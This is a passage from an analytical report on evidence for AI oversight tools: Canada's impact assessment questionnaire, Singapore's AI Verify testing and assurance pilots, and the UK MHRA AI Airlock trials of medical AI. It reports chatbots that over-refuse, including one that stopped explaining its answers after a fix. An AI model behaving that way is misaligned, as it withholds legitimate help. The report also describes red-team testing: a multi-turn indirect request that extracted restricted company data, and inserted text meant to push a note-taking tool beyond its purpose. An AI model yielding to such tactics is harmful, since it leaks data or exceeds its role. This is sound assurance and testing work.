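The peer review rules would change again to require reviewers to examine the assessment and its supporting documents, which the Secretariat had already told them to do in its guidance. Departments could no longer meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in an academic journal, because a journal's reviewers were unlikely to cover the full range of technical and ethical questions.

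The Secretariat also proposed to drop some duties. Departments would no longer have to release source code, because no other government software had that requirement. They would also no longer have to make separate plans for keeping a service running, because security policy already required such plans.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on the proposals until 8 January 2025 and planned to publish the amended directive in late spring. At least some of the proposals became binding. The Secretariat now tells departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments, whereas in 2023 it told them only to review and update them. The questionnaire also has 14 new questions on risk and seven on mitigation. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying American AI risk guidance in Canada.

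These changes are harder to trace to evidence than the 2023 changes. The consultation document gives a goal for each group of proposals and a short rationale for some, but it rarely describes the incident or gives the number of cases behind them. For example, it doesn't say how many departments had failed to comply. The new compliance reports look like a sensible response to the late and missing assessments, but that link is an inference.

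### What the questionnaire catches and misses

The reviews looked more closely at the directive's rules than at how people think while filling in the form. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) studied that thinking with 38 students on a university course about AI ethics. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Each team completed Canada's questionnaire, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or one from Microsoft. Half assessed an imaginary video chatbot for general use, and the others assessed a version that interviewed job candidates.

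After the exercise, half of the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent one for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Students also rated machine learning experts as more responsible for preventing harm, and this rating rose most among those who used Canada's form, by 0.42 points. Johnson and Heidari suggest that the form's detailed questions about safeguards may be the reason.

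The study had no control group, so an hour's discussion without any form might have changed the averages similarly. The differences between forms are more convincing evidence that the forms had an effect. Only the American form included a question about children, and several students who used it listed harm to children among their main concerns. Students who used Canada's form raised audit trails and the economic effects of automation. People tend to notice the harms that a form covers, so the choice of questions is important.

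One student also pointed out that no question on Canada's form made the team think critically about accessibility or about which groups the system might harm most. The government added questions about disability a few weeks later, before the study was published, so the two groups had found the same gap separately. Another student objected that the safeguard questions covered only whether a procedure existed, not what it had to contain. Several found the form a poor fit for the general-purpose chatbot, because its questions concern a specific decision and the chatbot had no fixed use. One team could not see how its answers turned into points, and a member wanted to know which alternatives would produce a lower score.

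Assessments completed by real departments can also be thin, even though departments know much more about their systems than the students knew about their imaginary product. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a published Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews, and found little discussion of why the tool might produce undesirable effects. The assessment recorded that the department had a process for handling unexpected effects, but not which design features might cause them. According to the World Privacy Forum, teams that combine several kinds of expertise produce better assessments.

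### The visa triage system

The immigration department's triage of visitor visa applications shows what an assessment can miss even when a department follows the procedure. The system sorts applications from abroad by risk level, which affects how quickly the department processes them. The department published its assessment in January 2022, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carried out a peer review.

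Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared these two documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit, an online forum. They analysed the official documents using the same three-part framework as the study of the register, then looked for experiences on Reddit that it did not cover. They found three main differences:

- The documents present the system as transparent, but applicants did not know how the department judged them and tried to work it out by comparing cases.
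- The documents describe one procedure for everyone, while applicants' experiences depended on their nationality and where they were applying from.
- Applicants described long, uncertain waits as a harm in themselves, and the assessment did not adequately capture this.

The study does not show that the triage system treated anyone unfairly. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and people who were refused or faced a long delay probably post more than those whose visas arrived on time. Users also could not know whether the triage system, an officer or an ordinary backlog had caused their problem. Some of their suspicion may concern Chinook, a separate spreadsheet-based tool that summarises applications for officers. The department says Chinook is not AI.

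The finding about waiting is still a serious criticism of the questionnaire, because a triage system most directly affects who waits and for how long. The form covers people's rights, health and economic interests. A long wait can affect all of these, but a team that thinks only about the final decision could easily overlook it. A question about how the system changes waiting times for different groups would be simple to add, and the department should already have the data to answer it.

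### Whether an assessment ever changed a system

None of these reviews and studies reports a department abandoning or redesigning a system because of an assessment. They also do not measure whether assessments reduced wrong decisions about clients.

Departments may have dropped projects after a bad score, but the portal would hardly show this because they have to publish an assessment only when they are about to put a system into use. If they also published the first assessment, from the design phase, readers could see which answers had changed by launch and ask why.

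Evidence about results is just as scarce. The directive requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient their systems are. But during the fourth review, more than five years after the directive took effect, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page for federal staff, still listed guidance on how to do this as "upcoming". The proposed records of complaints and overruled decisions would help, but they would include only errors that somebody noticed. To find out whether clients were better off, a department would also need to know how often its officers made mistakes before it introduced the software.

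## How Singapore tested AI applications in use

Singapore's early guidance relied on companies to assess themselves, much as Canada's assessments rely on departments to describe their own systems. But Singapore's government wanted companies to make claims about responsible AI that others could verify, according to the OECD. It therefore created AI Verify, which combined questions about a company's procedures with tests of its AI models.

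### The first toolkit

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), set out a plan for testing AI in July 2021 in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*, which grouped 12 ethical principles into four areas and proposed to test them through process checks and technical tests. The PDPC and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the toolkit on 25 May 2022 as a "Minimum Viable Product", a basic version meant to attract feedback, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*.

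A process check establishes whether a company follows a practice such as assessing possible harms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, maintains the toolkit. Its *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists technical tests for only three principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the others, a report depended on what the company could show about its procedures.

AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains that a company runs the technical tests by loading a saved copy of its model and a set of test data. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, examining which outputs follow from which inputs and ignoring the internal workings. For a model that approves or refuses loans, a fairness test might compare error rates for men and women. A robustness test might check whether a trivial change to an application reverses the decision, and an explainability test might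 estimate which details most influenced the decision.

The toolkit supported only supervised learning models, which developers train on examples with known answers. These models typically sort cases into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments.

Very little is public about what the first users found. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* names companies that IMDA and the PDPC consulted, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, but the list does not show whether the tests exposed any faults or led anyone to change a model. IMDA and the PDPC made the toolkit open source in June 2023, so companies can now use it without telling anyone.

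### Why the application needs its own tests

Generative AI did not fit this design. A tester can check a loan model's decision to approve or refuse against the right answer, but a chatbot can phrase a correct answer in many ways or give one that is half right. Many companies also use a text-generating large language model (LLM) through another company's cloud service, so they have no model file to load into the toolkit. IMDA's foundation built a separate toolkit for LLMs, Project Moonshot, and released an updated AI Verify framework in May 2025.

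Testing the LLM alone would also miss much of what can go wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a chatbot for travellers at Changi Airport in which one component filters questions, another searches the airport's information, an LLM writes the answer and a final component checks it. If the search returns last year's opening hours, even an excellent LLM will probably give the traveller the wrong time. The filter might also reject a reasonable question.

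The other components can also make an application safer than its LLM. The testing firm AIDX put the same questions to a customer service chatbot from the Malaysian-market supplier Fourtitude.ai and to the LLM inside it. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) reports that the chatbot was safer than the LLM, but the results are disguised in the published chart, so readers cannot tell how much safer.

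AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes tests of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages sent to it on WhatsApp. CheckMate resisted many attacks, which the testers attributed to design features such as the narrow range of answers it can give and the separate review of inputs and outputs. They found that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, were a poor guide to how robust the whole service was.

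### The 2025 pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot's main purpose was to identify and record emerging good practice in testing. The organisers also hoped to encourage a market for outside testing and improve the available tools, but they did not set out to certify the applications.

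AI Verify Foundation accepted only applications that used at least one LLM or a similar model handling several kinds of data, and that were live or being prepared for launch. An outside firm had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just the LLM, and a review of company procedures would not qualify.

Singapore announced the pilot on 11 February 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025) notes. Companies signed up that month, tested in March and April, and presented their findings in May, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*. The schedule was tight, and Standard Chartered Bank and its tester, PwC, spent a considerable part of it on contracts and internal risk reviews before testing began.

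The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. Fifteen summarised text, 13 searched documents for material to give the LLM, and ten held conversations; many did more than one of these. A person was involved in the process in 12 of the 17 applications, which makes errors less dangerous but the group less informative about fully automatic systems.

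### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital, had built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of growths, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it at scale without someone checking every summary. It had tried an off-the-shelf accuracy score and wanted something more reliable, so it worked with the software company SoftServe.

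AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) identifies two main risks: a summary might contain a wrong fact, or the recommendation might depart from the guidelines. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, with correct answers from medical experts. SoftServe wrote the guidelines as rules in the programming language Python and designed these checks:

| What the tester compares | What a mismatch may reveal |
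|---|---|
| The application's facts and the experts' facts | It misread the report |
| The application's recommendation and the experts' recommendation | It gave the wrong advice |
| The application's facts with one another | It contradicted itself, for example by giving a size for a growth when it had counted none |
| The application's recommendation and the one the rules produce from its own facts | It misapplied the guidelines |

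The test measured the accuracy of each fact and of the recommendation. The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose a patient has many growths, one of them large, and either fact alone calls for an early repeat examination. If the application misses the size, it will still recommend the right date. If it makes the same mistake with a patient who has a single large growth, it could recommend a dangerously late examination. A test of recommendations alone would count the first case as correct and so would not reveal this risk.

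Some mismatches came from the test, because SoftServe's rules left out a few unusual cases. The team also planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions but didn't during the pilot, so the answer key may contain errors. This affects another published finding, that extracting facts one at a time was much more accurate than extracting them all at once. The facts extracted one at a time were the answer key, so they would have matched it even if they were wrong.

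The hospital changed its prompt, the instructions to the LLM, so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. This made testing easier but did not by itself make the application more accurate. SoftServe suggested further changes, including a confidence score and a supporting quotation from the report for each fact. Cases with low scores could go to a doctor. The case study does not report whether the hospital adopted these suggestions or tested the application again.

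One hundred reports are enough to find common mistakes but too few to justify removing human checks. If the application had given the right advice in 95 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. Even with a perfect score, its true error rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. A perfect score on 1,000 reports would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. The hospital and SoftServe recognised the problem and proposed calculating how many examples they would need. The work took them only about 30 hours, so a larger test might be feasible if experts have time to supply the answers.

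### Choosing risks and finding test data

Deployers were most interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use, and harmful content. They chose which of these to test and usually had to leave something out. Fourtitude.ai's priorities for its chatbot were accuracy, ease of use and respect for racial, cultural and religious sensitivities, but AIDX, the outside firm that tested it, checked only for respect for those sensitivities and general safety. A customer who hears that an outside firm tested the chatbot might wrongly assume that someone had checked whether its answers about bills were accurate.

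Testing for only one risk can reward bad behaviour. A chatbot that refuses every question would pass a test for hateful language, but it would be useless. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI therefore checked for unnecessary refusals as well as toxic language and false information. It changed its priorities halfway through, after simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns.

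Suitable test data was scarce. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) concerns an assistant that the company Tookitaki made for bank staff who investigate possible money laundering. The testing firm Resaro had no real client data, so it created artificial alerts and had the assistant summarise them. Its 400 samples included 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate faults, such as misspelt names and negative ages.

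With artificial data, the tester knows which facts each summary should contain, but the data includes only the complications its makers thought of. Resaro measured precision, the share of facts in the summary that are correct, and recall, the share of the expected facts that the summary gets right. If a summary should contain ten facts but gives eight, of which six are correct, its precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 75 per cent and its recall is 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent. An investigator needs both to be high, since a summary with only one fact, correctly stated, has perfect precision but may omit the reason for the alert.

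The published cases differ widely in scale:

| Application | Test material | Reported staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | About 100 real reports | About 30 hours |
| Airport chatbot, tests for harmful answers | About 27,000 hostile prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| Fact-checker | 450 benchmark prompts, 386 from experts and 380 from an LLM | 137 hours for the tester alone |
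| Money-laundering assistant | 400 summaries and 300 questions | About 150 hours |
| Bank emails to clients | 20 invented clients at first, more added later | About 620 hours |

The number of prompts is a poor measure of a test's quality. An LLM can write thousands of variations on one idea, while a bank's experts may need hours to invent one realistic client with an unusual portfolio. Staff time was the main expense in these cases. Staff spent 620 hours on the Standard Chartered test, while using LLMs cost only a few hundred dollars.

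### AI models as graders

People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so many testers had another LLM grade them. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) explains how PwC did this for a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. PwC turned the bank's instructions to the tool into a checklist, including a ban on promising returns. An LLM then checked each draft against every item, and human experts graded some of the drafts for comparison.

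The airport chatbot's graders needed more adjustment. Guardrails AI revised them three or four times before their results agreed well enough with what the airport wanted. The grader for false information split each answer into claims and looked for support in the airport's material. This can catch a shop the chatbot invented, but the grader will accept wrong opening hours if they appear in that material.

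A grader that makes few mistakes can still badly distort a result when most answers are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. The grader catches 90 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. It flags 18 + 49 = 67 answers, so the error rate appears to be 6.7 per cent when it is 2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are right. Readers therefore need to know how often a grader agrees with experts, separately for right and wrong answers. The Standard Chartered and airport case studies describe such comparisons but omit the figures.

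Simpler methods sometimes work better. The hospital's fixed rules give the same result every time and are easy to inspect. In a case from AI Verify Foundation (2025), the technology company NCS and its tester, Parasoft, used software that scans for known security weaknesses to check code rewritten by an AI assistant. But such methods need output in a predictable form, and a list of forbidden words can't catch all the ways an email to a client could break a rule.

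Even a reliable score needs a standard to compare it with. The testing firm PRISM Eval rated the airport chatbot's answers from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (a full and detailed harmful answer), and counted 3 or more as a failure. It also measured how many steps an attacker needed on average to get a harmful answer. But nobody had agreed how many steps a public chatbot should withstand, so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, quoted on the web page for the pilot's successor, said running the tests was easy compared with choosing them and interpreting the results.

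### How far to trust the lessons

In Jowell's terms this was a process pilot, because it examined how to carry out tests, not whether testing makes AI safer. The evidence on how to carry out tests is fairly good. One example from the hospital was enough to show that a correct recommendation can conceal a factual error, and several firms working separately ran into the same shortage of test data.

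The pilot offers much weaker support for general claims about AI applications. The deployers volunteered, and companies with an embarrassing product had good reason not to. The organisers had no comparison group of untested applications, so they could not tell whether testing prevented mistakes the deployers would otherwise have missed. They also wrote the main report, and the participants supplied the case studies. The testing firms had services to sell. The report's conclusion that companies need outside testers and human experts is plausible, but nearly everyone involved stood to gain from it.

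Confidentiality further limits the evidence. Three of the 17 deployers are anonymous, and the case studies give methods, hours and difficulties but generally leave out the scores. For example, they describe how PwC tested the bank's emails but not how many contained errors.

Singapore let companies keep their scores private and in return learned a lot about how they tested. There is a reasonable argument for this, because when New York required employers to publish their audit results, some paid for audits and then withheld the results. Singapore's arrangement works well for a government that wants to write testing guidance, but it does very little for patients or bank clients who want to know whether a particular application works.

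### The starter kit

IMDA published a draft guide to testing on 29 May 2025, the same day as the pilot report, according to MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025). The draft covered false information, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and hostile prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) added bias in decisions to that list after feedback from more than 60 companies. The kit is voluntary and focuses on tests before launch.

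Singapore's testing process has three steps. A company first chooses the relevant risks and sets the score its application must reach. It then tests the application's final output and, if that falls short, the individual components. Finally, it compares the results with its chosen score and decides what to fix. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) rejects a universal pass mark because a medical application must be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries.

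To test for bias, the kit recommends comparing results across groups, as New York's impact ratios do. It also recommends changing one characteristic at a time. A tester could submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and see whether the tool's recommendation changes. This avoids New York's problem with applicants who do not state their sex, because the tester writes the CVs. However, changing only the name would not detect a tool that penalises career breaks, which are more common among women, unless the tester varied those too.

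IMDA names the pilot as a major source for the kit, and the kit's advice to test components closely matches the hospital's experience. But IMDA also drew on workshops, research and government security experts, and it released the first draft alongside the pilot report, so it is hard to tell where any particular recommendation came from.

Companies can run some of the tests through Project Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* demonstrates a test for data leaks. An LLM grades the answers, and the software converts the score into a rating from A to E. The ratings are easy to understand, but a company still has to decide which ones are good enough for its customers.

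### Later rounds

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that the new scheme also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and lets sector regulators take part. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organisers must be able to learn something from a new application that they did not learn from earlier cases. Participants can refuse to involve a regulator, and their results stay confidential unless they ask to share them. The scheme does not certify products, but Singapore has since announced a programme to accredit the testers.

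By May 2026 the pilot and sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 13 cases from that year, including a hiring agent, a legal search service and a chatbot for children. Changi General Hospital, Fourtitude.ai and NCS all returned with new projects, which suggests they found the first round worth the effort. The government ran a separate trial of AI agents with Google. Rajah & Tann's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that the results showed promise for public services but also risks to privacy and security.

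AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights*, one of the 2026 cases, gives a much fuller account of what went wrong. City Developments Limited (CDL), a property group, built a chatbot that lets managers ask about the group's homes, offices, hotels and finances. Each manager is allowed to see only some of this information. Before launch, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the chatbot for wrong figures, leaks between departments and resistance to hostile prompts.

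Knovel asked for the same figure in different words and compared the answers with CDL's own data. To look for leaks, it compared what restricted and authorised accounts could learn, using seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business. Each test ended in a pass or a fail, and the tests involved about 1,000 interactions.

The chatbot refused direct requests for restricted information. But after several legitimate questions, an indirect request could get it to reveal or correct information that the manager was not allowed to see. A test that asked each question in a new conversation would have missed this.

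The chatbot also answered "unknown" to some questions for which CDL had a figure. In another published example of inconsistency, it gave the average remaining lease on one property as 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another. The case study describes this as more than rounding, but the example is less convincing because 0.0177 rounds to 0.02 and both figures amount to about a week.

CDL then changed the system, and Knovel repeated the tests. The leak was gone and the figures were consistent, but the changes had made the chatbot too cautious. It had started refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained this well in the earlier tests. Without the second round, CDL might have launched a chatbot whose figures managers could no longer trace.

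The work took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50. Because Knovel tested the same application before and after the changes, its findings are better evidence of improvement than a single round of tests. They show that CDL closed the gaps Knovel had found, but the case study gives no pass rates for either round and does not report whether CDL restored the explanations.

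## Supervised trials of medical AI in the United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has used trials of medical AI mainly to find weaknesses in its own rules. Its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, accepts companies whose products don't fit those rules well.

Software counts as a medical device in the UK if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. The stated "intended purpose" also determines the device's risk class. Manufacturers can certify most devices in the lowest class, Class I, themselves, but for higher classes they need an approved body, an independent organisation authorised to check devices. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), much of this system is based on the assumption that devices behave predictably and stay the same after approval. A product built on an LLM may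 give different answers to the same question, and may behave differently when another company updates the underlying model.

Taking part in the Airlock does not get a product approved. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the scheme as "not a route to market".

### How the Airlock works

For the second phase, companies had three weeks in the summer of 2025 to apply, and 51 did. About three-quarters of the applications came from micro and small enterprises, and only 14 per cent concerned products already on the market. The MHRA checked the applications against its eligibility criteria, interviewed shortlisted applicants and chose seven products that would raise the same few regulatory problems in different ways. A governance board confirmed the choice. Products selected this way are useful for finding gaps in the rules, but they can't be used to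 estimate how common a problem is across medical AI.

Officials then study each product with its developer and write a test plan. They also do a gap analysis, looking for legislation, standards or guidance that is ambiguous, incomplete, outdated or poorly suited to AI. For example, manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale, but MHRA found it unclear which aspects of an AI system's behaviour they should monitor, how often, and how large a change should concern them.

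The testing takes place in up to three environments:

- **Simulation:** regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and developers work through invented scenarios in a workshop.
- **Virtual:** the developer tests the product on data in a controlled setting.
- **Real-world:** the developer runs the product in the setting it was built for, but separately from patient care.

The name of the last environment is misleading. The MHRA defines "real-world testing" as the use of retrospective or synthetic (artificial) data and states that it is not a clinical investigation. No patient's treatment depended on the outputs under test, which protected patients but also meant the trials could not show whether a product made anyone's care better or worse.

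Only three of the seven products in phase 2 were due to go beyond the simulation. The case studies of the other four are based mainly on workshop discussions.

### The pilot

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It took four products from 36 applications, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026), a profile of the sandbox. MHRA summarises the results as follows:

| Company | What it tried | Reported result |
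|---|---|---|
| Philips | Having an LLM write artificial radiology reports for testing AI when real data is scarce | It produced realistic reports, but the LLM that graded them had limitations |
| AutoMedica | Having an LLM draw its answers from verified clinical sources | It made fewer errors than a general-purpose model alone |
| OncoFlow | Showing clinicians how an AI reached its cancer treatment recommendations | Clinicians called this "extremely important" |
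| Newton's Tree | Monitoring AI continuously after a hospital starts using it | Monitoring could reveal clinicians relying too heavily on the AI |

OncoFlow's survey is good evidence that clinicians want explanations, but it does not show that explanations help them notice a wrong recommendation. AutoMedica's comparison comes closer to testing safety, though even the reduced number of errors may be too high for a hospital.

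Phase 2 addressed three problems that MHRA considered critical and still unresolved after the pilot: how to keep a product within its intended purpose, how to monitor and update it, and how to measure the performance of AI that analyses samples such as tissue. MHRA dates phase 2 from April 2025 to March 2026, but the participants joined only in October, and some were still testing or analysing their results in April and May.

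### When a note-taking tool changes class

Tortus is a tool that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and uses an LLM to write a clinical note or referral letter. The clinician must review the text before adding it to the patient's record. The manufacturer had already certified Tortus as a Class I medical device, so the trial concerned when it would belong in a higher class.

The company describes two ways this could happen in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection of participants' reports. The company could deliberately add a function, such as recommending clinical guidelines or ordering tests. The LLM could also go beyond its intended role, for instance by recording a diagnosis that nobody had made.

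The company set out to measure the unintended kind, which it calls drift. Its method has four steps:

1. Software splits each note into short pieces.
2. It checks each piece against the transcript and anything the clinician typed in.
3. If a piece has no support there, another LLM judges whether it could change a diagnosis, change a prescription or affect clinical decisions in some other way.
4. If the answer is yes for any piece, the whole note counts as showing drift.

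The company used this method to test two safeguards. One, called the Shell, checks the finished note for unsupported statements and removes or rewrites them. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types and is meant to stop requests outside the tool's purpose, such as asking for the most likely diagnosis.

The company first used simulated consultations, into which it inserted typed text designed to change the tool's behaviour. It then used real consultations in "shadow" mode, meaning that a parallel copy of the system processed them without affecting the clinician's own note or storing patient data. The table gives the share of notes that showed drift:

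| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The 30 per cent figure may be a misprint, because the standard deviation printed beside it fits a share of about 40 per cent. The higher share would also agree better with the company's statistical analysis, which found that in real consultations the Shell accounted for the improvement and the Context Guardrail made no significant difference.

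The Guardrail worked in the simulation because the company had inserted the kind of instructions it was built to stop, which real clinicians rarely typed. It may still be useful for the few who do, but a regulator who saw only the simulated results would have overestimated its value in ordinary use. This is the trial's best evidence for the MHRA's recommendation that manufacturers test under realistic conditions and plan their monitoring before launch.

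The drift figures need careful reading because a single doubtful statement is enough to count a whole note. On average, only 2.9 per cent of the pieces in a real note showed drift without safeguards, and about 1.2 per cent did with both safeguards. If each note has 20 pieces and each piece has a 1.2 per cent chance of drift, about a fifth of notes will contain drift.

Drift was also almost the same as hallucination, the usual word for an LLM's unsupported statements. Without safeguards, 3.0 per cent of the pieces in real notes had no support in the source, and 2.9 per cent showed drift. The two figures come from samples of different sizes, but the simulated results are just as close. The LLM used to judge the notes evidently classified nearly every unsupported statement as one that could affect a clinical decision.

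One of the company's examples is a note recording that the clinician had told the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not done. This false record could harm the patient, but it does not turn a note-taking tool into one that gives medical advice. In its introduction to the case, MHRA similarly says that manufacturers should control hallucinations as safety risks, whereas a function designed to support clinical decisions may extend the device's intended purpose and raise its class. On that view, the 39 per cent is how often Tortus without its safeguards made a mistake that might matter clinically. The company argues that such mistakes also move the tool into Class IIa, the next class up.

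The trial did not settle when help with documentation becomes influence over clinical decisions, and workshop participants reached no consensus on it. The workshop was supposed to produce a checklist for recognising drift, which clinicians could apply to notes to provide a standard for the automated measure. Participants instead discussed possible errors and features, and the company wrote the checklist questions later. The company, which sells a tool with a system for reducing hallucinations, concluded that makers of all such tools should consider including one, but it proposed no level of drift that should trigger reclassification.

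### When a wellbeing app becomes a device

The digital healthcare company Numan brought its AI health coach, Nu, to the trials. Nu gives patients on a weight-loss programme general advice on food, exercise and habits, and Numan does not consider it a medical device. The company wanted to know whether Nu would count as one if it could explain blood test results or remember a patient's history.

The MHRA reports that workshop participants were comfortable with the product giving general lifestyle advice but saw it differently once it explained a particular patient's results. Features that were harmless individually could together make the product look like a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but paid far more attention to what the product did when they assessed specific versions of it.

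A workshop is fairly good evidence on this point because the problem is how people interpret a rule. If regulators, clinicians and developers read the rule differently, companies probably will too. The MHRA recommends that manufacturers periodically review their features together and use sample outputs to show what a product does. It is also considering publishing intended purpose statements alongside device registrations. Nobody currently verifies these statements when a Class I device enters the market, so publication would at least let outsiders compare a company's description with its product.

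### Approving updates in advance

Manufacturers of medical AI often need to change a product after launch, for example because a supplier withdraws the LLM it depends on. Under the existing rules, a significant change may require a new assessment. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree certain changes in advance. The plan lists the permitted changes, the tests each must pass, the results that would block it and how to return to an earlier version. If a supplier released a new LLM, the manufacturer could switch to it without a full reassessment once the updated product passed the agreed tests.

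UK law had no formal provisions for these plans when phase 2 began, and the draft regulations published in 2026 would allow them only for products that an approved body oversees. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, nevertheless tried one on Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses a patient's hospital notes for a clinician to accept, edit or rewrite. NHS England intends to self-certify the tool as Class I, without an approved body, so the draft provisions for these plans would not cover it.

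In a case study that the MHRA published alongside one from Tortus, NHS England describes a test that replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a newer LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model summarised two weeks of artificial clinical notes, and another LLM graded the summaries. The newer model's summaries were more complete and more concise but less readable, apparently because they packed in more information.

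The team had decided beforehand that no measure should get significantly worse, and that completeness and groundedness (whether the notes support what the summary states) should improve significantly. Readability got worse and groundedness showed no significant change, so the update failed the team's own test. The case study treats the result as a sign that the monitoring works and concludes that people must still interpret the figures. That is sensible, but advance approval is worth little if the manufacturer can reinterpret a failed test afterwards. The plan needs to state who may overrule a result and on what grounds.

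The team also found that telling the LLM to write as a senior consultant made its summaries more complete, while telling it to write as an administrative assistant made them more readable. Changing a sentence or two of instructions can therefore measurably alter a medical tool's output, which supports NHS England's view that such edits may need the same controls as a new model.

When the team ran the same notes through the system 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely. The team decided that this measure was probably inadequate and switched to a method based on 49 questions from clinicians. An LLM answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the answers. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy recorded in the notes, the two answers will differ, revealing the omission.

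In a third test, the team looked for gradual failure by introducing an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes. They expected the summaries to get worse, but the scores didn't reflect a change. The LLM could infer enough about the disease from the accompanying symptoms, and the disease was equally unfamiliar to the LLM grading the summaries. Completeness fell only when the team deleted the symptoms and other context, but that also left less information to summarise. The team suggested monitoring incoming notes for unfamiliar content and collecting user feedback quickly, because a grader with the same gaps in knowledge as the tool may miss its mistakes.

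The MHRA states that all three products selected for fuller testing went through virtual and real-world tests. But NHS England reports that all its evidence came from a simulated environment and synthetic data, with no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure. It calls the approach plausible but not proven in live conditions.

### Whether clinicians keep checking

Many medical AI tools depend on a clinician to catch their mistakes. The MHRA concluded that this check may weaken as a tool proves reliable and people get used to it, so manufacturers should not treat it as a fixed safeguard.

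An improvement in the software could then make the whole process less safe. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 1,000 notes, and clinicians catch nine of them. A better version makes only five serious mistakes, but clinicians catch only two because they have grown used to correct notes. Three mistakes now reach patients' records instead of one. These numbers are invented, and the Airlock did not measure the real ones.

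The evidence from phase 2 is mostly opinion. Tortus's notes reached a precision of 0.989, meaning that the source supported 98.9 per cent of their content, and workshop participants thought that such reliable results might lead users to check less. Nobody followed a group of clinicians to see whether they did. NHS England had planned to test for over-reliance but lacked the time and an established group of users. The pilot's work with Newton's Tree offers some support for the participants' view, since MHRA reports that monitoring could detect clinicians relying too much on AI when they were tired or short of time. The view is plausible, but the trials do not show how quickly checking declines or how many mistakes get through.

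NHS England's software can record how much a clinician changes each summary before accepting it. If the number of changes falls, the summaries may have improved, or the clinician may have stopped checking them. A hospital could tell which by having a second clinician check a random sample of accepted summaries. If the second clinician found few mistakes, that would suggest the summaries had improved.

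The right standard for the software is also unclear. Some members of the Airlock's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee such accuracy themselves. Comparing the software with current practice seems fairer than demanding perfection, provided that the comparison considers how serious the errors are, since a misspelt street name and a wrong drug dose each count as one error.

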